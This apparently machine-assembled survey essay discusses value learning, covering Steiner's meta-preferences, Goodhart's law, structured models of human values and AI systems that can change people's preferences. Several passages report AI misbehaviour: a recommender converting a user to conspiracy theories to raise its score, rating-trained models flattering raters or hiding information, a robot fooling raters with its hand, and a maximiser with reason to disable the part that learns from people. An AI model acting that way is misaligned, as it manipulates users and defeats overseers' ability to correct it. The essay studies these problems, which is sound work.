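Behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, so a value learner also needs assumptions about people. Designers usually supply these, for example by choosing the Boltzmann formula. Steiner would rather have an AI system learn the assumptions from people, by learning how people interpret one another and then interpreting people in the same way.

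### Learning how people interpret one another

Someone who says "ignore him, he's just hungry" is telling her friends to discount some of what he says he wants. Steiner's proposal would use remarks like this as data, along with people's excuses and the corrections they offer when somebody misreads them.

In a later series of posts, "Reducing Goodhart", Steiner calls people's opinions about how others should interpret them "meta-preferences". These opinions cover which wants a person endorses and what to do when wants conflict. For example, when Steiner says he likes dancing, he thinks of it as one part of a day, like taking the bus, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he thinks of a sensation that lasts a few seconds. A learner that scored both on one scale might conclude that sugar gives more pleasure per minute and keep him at home eating it. Steiner finds it obvious that he shouldn't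 give up dancing for sugar, and he wants the learner to learn that too.

One can say that a reluctant addict wants heroin, or that he doesn't, without disputing any of the facts. Steiner thinks the system should use the interpretation that the addict would want it to use. This is circular, because the system has to interpret him to find out which one that is. If it starts by relying on what people say, it will infer that he wants to quit and give his craving little weight. If it starts by relying on what people do, it may infer that he wants it to take the craving seriously. Steiner accepts the circularity in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series. He leaves open how little information a system can start with, and how to turn people's meta-preferences into changes in the way it learns.

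### Optimising one interpretation too hard

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Steiner's example is a test of 100 questions. The scores show roughly how much students know until schools start doing whatever raises them, and then schools end up teaching the answers to those 100 questions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study the same effect in systems that learn from reward and propose a way to measure its size. The law predicts that optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true objective beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective.

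Steiner can't describe the danger this way, because he denies that people have a true objective. In his version, the danger is that making the world extremely good by one interpretation of someone's values is often bad by other reasonable interpretations. This version is more practical because a system can measure how much its models of those values disagree, whereas nobody can measure how far a model is from true values that nobody has seen. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, though, since models trained on the same records may share a mistake.

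Steiner imagines a system with ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine of them rate a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that uses averages will serve this meal rather than a stew that all ten models rate at 7. Averaging would make sense if exactly one model were correct and each were equally likely to be it. If there is no correct model, that reason no longer applies, and Steiner would rather the system gave more weight to the pessimistic models, which would lead it to serve the stew. The example also assumes that a point is worth the same in every model, and Steiner says that comparing preferences across models is an open problem.

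Steiner advises keeping the world within the range where the models broadly agree. He doesn't think a wonderful outcome lies outside that range, because the idea of what a person wants stops making sense there. A commenter objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner's rule could still favour the option the models disagree about least, but it would give little guidance if they disagreed badly about all the options.

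Another commenter pointed out that Goodhart's law is a warning about the best case, in which true values exist and a system only has to find them. If they don't exist, the difficulty remains and may get worse. Steiner's change of view means designers should look for signs that the system is entering unfamiliar situations rather than for a perfect target, but it doesn't make a powerful optimiser any safer.

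Steiner also considers how well some existing safety methods would work on this view. One method is to check results carefully. Dolphins rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring in may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces, but their trainers can inspect the whole pool before giving a reward. Checking an AI system works as long as people understand what the system is doing. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball gave it good ratings when it had only put its hand between the ball and the camera. Another method is to have a system imitate human reasoning but do it faster. Steiner thinks this would work fairly well because the system would share people's caution about extremes, but he doubts that it could become much more capable and still reason like a person.

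### What language models have learned from human text

Language models learn from text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another, which is close to the data that Steiner's proposal needs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the models may have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean, since they often use those words in the right contexts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judged that the language models of the time handled combinations of concepts poorly and would be poor models of people by themselves.

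Language models can state a meta-preference more easily than they can act on one. Steiner notes that a model can readily state that it is wrong to call bank robbery good, but it is harder to get the model to change how it interprets him after he describes in words how he wants to be interpreted. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, had a similar problem: it often kept giving people's old answers after researchers changed its instructions. This is only weak evidence about other language models, because Centaur's developers trained it to predict choices rather than to follow instructions.

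Designers could also write people's values down in ordinary language and give the text to the system. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that text can include the reasons for people's preferences, which a ranking of preferences leaves out, but that plain text doesn't specify what values are or how they are structured. For example, "Respect her independence" leaves open whether a system should remind a woman about her medicine.

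A commenter on one of Jessica Taylor's essays suggested a more direct method, training a system to predict a large collection of human judgements. Taylor replied that the system would learn what people say about their values, which they sometimes misrepresent. She also saw no way to train a system to report its true estimate of what someone wants, because wants are states of mind and nobody has the correct answers to check it against. If Steiner is right, there is no single hidden answer for the system to find. But Taylor's objection still matters on his view, because people discount what someone says under social pressure and would presumably want an AI system to do the same.

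Current research has moved only part of the way towards learning how people want to be interpreted. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely on preferences instead. They also report that researchers are replacing human raters with artificial data and language model judges, and worry that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a model. This would be a particular problem for Steiner's proposal, because a language model judge applies the interpretation of people it has already learned, which the people themselves would have to correct.

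Language models have probably learned a lot about how people interpret one another. Whether the models act on this knowledge depends on the rest of their training. A model that can explain why a reluctant addict might not really want heroin could still learn to give him whatever he rates most highly.

### Recording why people want things

A utility function can record that Miriam would rather be vaccinated against flu than not, but not that her reason is to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks leaving out such reasons makes value learning look harder than it is.

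The difficulty, according to de Font-Reaulx, is that people care about many things they never get a chance to show. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when a music service predicts that someone will like a band she has never heard, but they can't help with catastrophes that have never happened. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin surely wants, such as staying healthy.

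His proposal is for AI systems to make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome *o* to a person is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *r*(*o*) is how much she values outcome *o* for its own sake. The impact of *o* on another outcome *x* is the expected value of what happens regarding *x* if *o* occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Both expected values use her own probabilities.

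Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. She expects −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so the impact is 6. If a sore arm counts as −1 for her, the vaccine is worth 5. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth −1 and she wouldn't get it.

A system that sees Miriam get vaccinated could infer that she doesn't want to catch flu, then predict that she would also like to sit away from a colleague who has it. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program might instead conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. A helper that acted on that conclusion could book her injections that give her no protection.

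The system needs to know Miriam's beliefs as well as her wants, but her visit to the clinic doesn't separate them. The impact would also be 6 if flu were worth only −20 to her and she thought the vaccine cut her risk by 30 percentage points. The system could ask her what she believes, or watch what else she does to avoid flu. But her beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants to smoke only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke.

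De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people compute expected values in a common currency. But the experiments on circular preferences suggest that some people sometimes compare gambles without giving each one a value, so his formula won't describe every choice. The chain of reasons also has to end in things that a person values for their own sake. Steiner could ask his question again about those things, because he thinks nothing about the heroin user settles whether relief from craving is something the user values for its own sake.

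Zhi-Xuan and colleagues change the structure in another way, by keeping a person's values separate for longer. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. A woman with two job offers first judges each by several standards, such as how interesting, useful and well paid the work is. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can before she chooses.

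The middle stage can fail to produce a ranking. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, someone can stay in a democratic country and risk poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred pounds a year in one country should make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this gap, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers can always be ranked or are equal. A system that used one would recommend a country anyway, whereas a system that allowed for gaps could tell her that it can't rank the two and leave the decision to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that find such gaps in people's preferences.

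Their scheme can also include something like a set point. In one version of the middle stage, some values must stay within a range while the person maximises others. The resident with the heating dial might want the lowest bill she can get while keeping her house between 18 and 21 degrees.

Extra structure makes the inference harder, because there are more ways to explain each choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal enough about the concepts behind them. Language models could supply some of the missing information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also have the system assume that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, and so give more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. This allows for more mistakes than assuming that people are optimal, but it is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

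They also think that an AI system with broad duties should follow the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than one person's preferences, because preferences vary with time and context. The people the system affects should agree on those standards. A good human assistant manages without a complete list of her employer's wants, so the system would have less to learn. But people would have to agree on what a good assistant does when her employer asks for something harmful, which would take negotiation as much as learning.

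*Full-Stack Alignment* similarly calls for "thick" models of value, which include the reasons and social meanings behind people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this proposal mostly describes what coherent values would look like and gives no way to train a system to have them.

### When the system can change the person

A system that learns what a person wants while serving her may also change her wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how the system could gain by changing them. In their example, Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or not. At first he hates them, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100.

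Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth 0. A system that looks three steps ahead, and scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him conspiracy theories every time, so it converts him. It does this without any special motive to manipulate people, because Bob's preferences are part of the world that its actions affect, and changing them raises the total.

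Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Another common method, which trains language models on people's ratings of finished answers, is closer to judging everything by what the person thinks at the end. A model can then gain by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and each has a weakness:

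| What the system maximises or requires | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's wants at that moment | It turns her into someone who is easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with the whole course of events, by her final wants | It can ignore every objection she made along the way |
| Satisfaction by her initial wants | It holds her to views that she would have outgrown |
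| Satisfaction by the wants she would have had without the system | It can't help her to improve on those wants |
| Satisfaction at each moment, as long as her wants develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It can still influence her, and it can't plan ahead |
| Satisfaction by one set of wants that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which set that is |
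| Results no worse than doing nothing, by all the wants she could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Using initial wants does not remove the reason to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but poetry would not make him happy, and if he becomes a poet he will come to dislike it. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write and keep encouraging him after he wants to stop.

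Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some bad incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first step loses 100 points. But it will recommend clickbait, which gets attention now and makes people distrust its recommendations later, a loss that a system with a longer horizon would take into account.

The mathematics of Bob's case could also describe a change that most people would welcome, such as when someone hates exercise but would love it after the first week and be glad that a trainer had pushed him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the correct rule from the formal description alone. Their conclusion is close to Steiner's, because somebody has to decide which version of the person has authority, and neither version's preferences can settle that.

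Kanwal and Tran would let systems influence people within limits. They think influence is unavoidable, and cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their news feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They borrow mathematics from control theory to describe how preferences change over time, but they don't claim that people are control systems. On their account, a person's preferences have layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. All the layers change, partly because of the tools the person uses.

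One proposal is that a system should increase a person's well-being subject to five constraints. It should not create conflict between her layers of preference. When she looks back, she should still approve of what happened. The system may shift her preferences only a limited distance from how they would have developed under some baseline. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

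Suppose someone's enjoyment of long articles, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 7 without a certain app but drops by half a point each month with it. The gap between the two scores is 0.5 after one month, 1 after two, 1.5 after three and 2 after four. Kanwal and Tran limit influence by capping both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. If the gap may never exceed 1, the app breaks the rule in the third month. If the gap may reach 5 but the sum may not exceed 4, the app breaks the rule in the fourth month, when the sum reaches 5.

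The constraints compensate for one another's weaknesses. Bob would approve of his conversion when he looked back on it, so the rule about looking back wouldn't protect him. The limit on influence probably would, and so would the rule about factual beliefs if the conspiracy theories were false. But Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences are already getting worse, for example because of an addiction. They also leave open how to measure change in a person's preferences and how much of it to allow. Their target is the person's "true experienced well-being", which a system would have to estimate. Steiner would expect several reasonable estimates and no fact about which one is true.

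### Asking people again

Rohin Shah argues for continuing human feedback with the example of a self-driving car that has to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. One could in principle calculate every turn of the wheel in advance from the exact weather, traffic and road friction, but in practice small errors would add up until the car crashed, so engineers let the car look at the road and correct its course.

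A system that learned one utility function and followed it forever would be like the car without sensors. People's wants will change as technology changes their lives, so Shah thinks any plan for a long-running system needs some way for it to keep learning what they want. It could regularly ask them, for example. The system and its users would then form a kind of feedback loop, whether or not each user is a feedback loop too.

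Shah points out that if a system always maximises its current estimate of what people want, it has a reason to switch off the part that learns from them, because a revised estimate would lead it to do things that score worse on the current one. Shah also notes that the driver in the car comparison knows she wants to go to Los Angeles, but people don't fully know what they want from the future, so somebody has to look after the process by which they find out as well.

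Carroll and colleagues' example shows why asking again may not be enough. If the system has converted Bob to conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them every time it checks. Feedback corrects the system's mistakes about a person only while the person's answers are reasonably independent of the system.

### Watching what people resist

Nobody appears to have built a value learner on the view that people are control systems, so the design described here is inferred from Powers's theory. Such a learner would observe what happens when something disturbs the quantities a person keeps steady. From this it would learn what those quantities are, their set points, and how strongly she defends each one. The closest existing work is Powers and colleagues' program that identified which aspect of a red ball a participant was controlling, and the control models that Parker, Tyson and colleagues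 fitted to people following a target.

In a simple case, the learner could calculate the woman's set point. When the weather outside her shed warmed from 5 degrees to 15, the temperature inside rose from 19.71 to 19.90, so her heating let through about 1/51 of the change. By the equation for the loop, that fraction is 1/(1 + *G*), so her gain *G* is about 50, and the same equation then gives a set point of 20. The learner could then stop heating at 20 degrees.

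A value learner could find conflicts by looking for cases where a lot of effort has little result, as when the heater and the air conditioner worked against each other in the shed. A person who buys biscuits every week and hides them on a high shelf may have a similar conflict. A learner that looked only at how many biscuits she eats would help her keep that number steady, even though it satisfies neither of her conflicting goals. If Powers is right, the learner would do better to ask her about the higher goals behind the conflict, as a therapist does in the method of levels.

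How strongly someone defends a thing is a poor measure of how much it matters to her. An addict may work hard to keep up his supply and still wish he could stop. A person may react at once when a neighbour takes her parking space, but not when high fees slowly reduce her pension, because she hasn't noticed them. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to protect people from influence. If a system changed Bob's opinions slowly enough, he might never resist, and afterwards he would resist any attempt to change them back.

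The method would also fail for wants that have no set point, such as the wish to give as many families as possible a mosquito net. The system would have to disrupt people's lives on purpose or wait for accidents to do it, and some disruptions would be wrong to cause, such as hiding a man's insulin to find out whether he wants it. Reading error signals from the brain, as Worley hoped to do, would make this disruption unnecessary, but it wouldn't show what the signals are about.

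Resistance could still be useful as a warning. If a resident keeps turning the heating back up after a system turns it down, the system is interfering with something she cares about at that moment, however that should be described. A designer could make the system stop and ask her whenever this happens. This wouldn't require a theory of her values, but it would miss any change she didn't notice.

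### Whether it is enough to do better than people do alone

A defender of the agent model can accept many of these criticisms and still doubt that value learning needs such large changes. Taylor's answer to Steiner was that an AI system only has to do better than people would without its help. Carroll and colleagues similarly respond to their own discouraging results by pointing out that people often help one another in ways both sides find acceptable, even though there is no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences change.

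This is a good reply when the system's task is limited. A heating program that treats the resident as trading comfort against money will set the wrong temperature on some evenings. But if it cuts her bill by a fifth and she can still adjust the temperature herself, she is better off on almost any reasonable description of what she wants. Replacing its utility function with a theory of her reasons, her layers of preference and her set points might improve the program slightly, but would take much more work.

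The reply weakens as the system searches more widely. A program that tries a few heating schedules produces evenings much like those the resident has already had. One that could also choose her house, her job and her friends would find arrangements that score very well on its model of her but that other reasonable models would reject. If Goodhart's law holds here, a simple agent model could help her until the search passes some critical breadth and harm her beyond it, and she would have no obvious way to locate that point in advance.

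"Better" also has to mean better by somebody's standards. One of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare applies Taylor's idea strictly. The result must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wants the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone meets that requirement. A looser rule would let the system do more, but it would have to give some of his possible opinions less weight than others. If the system simply asked him afterwards, he would say that the conspiracy theories had improved his life.
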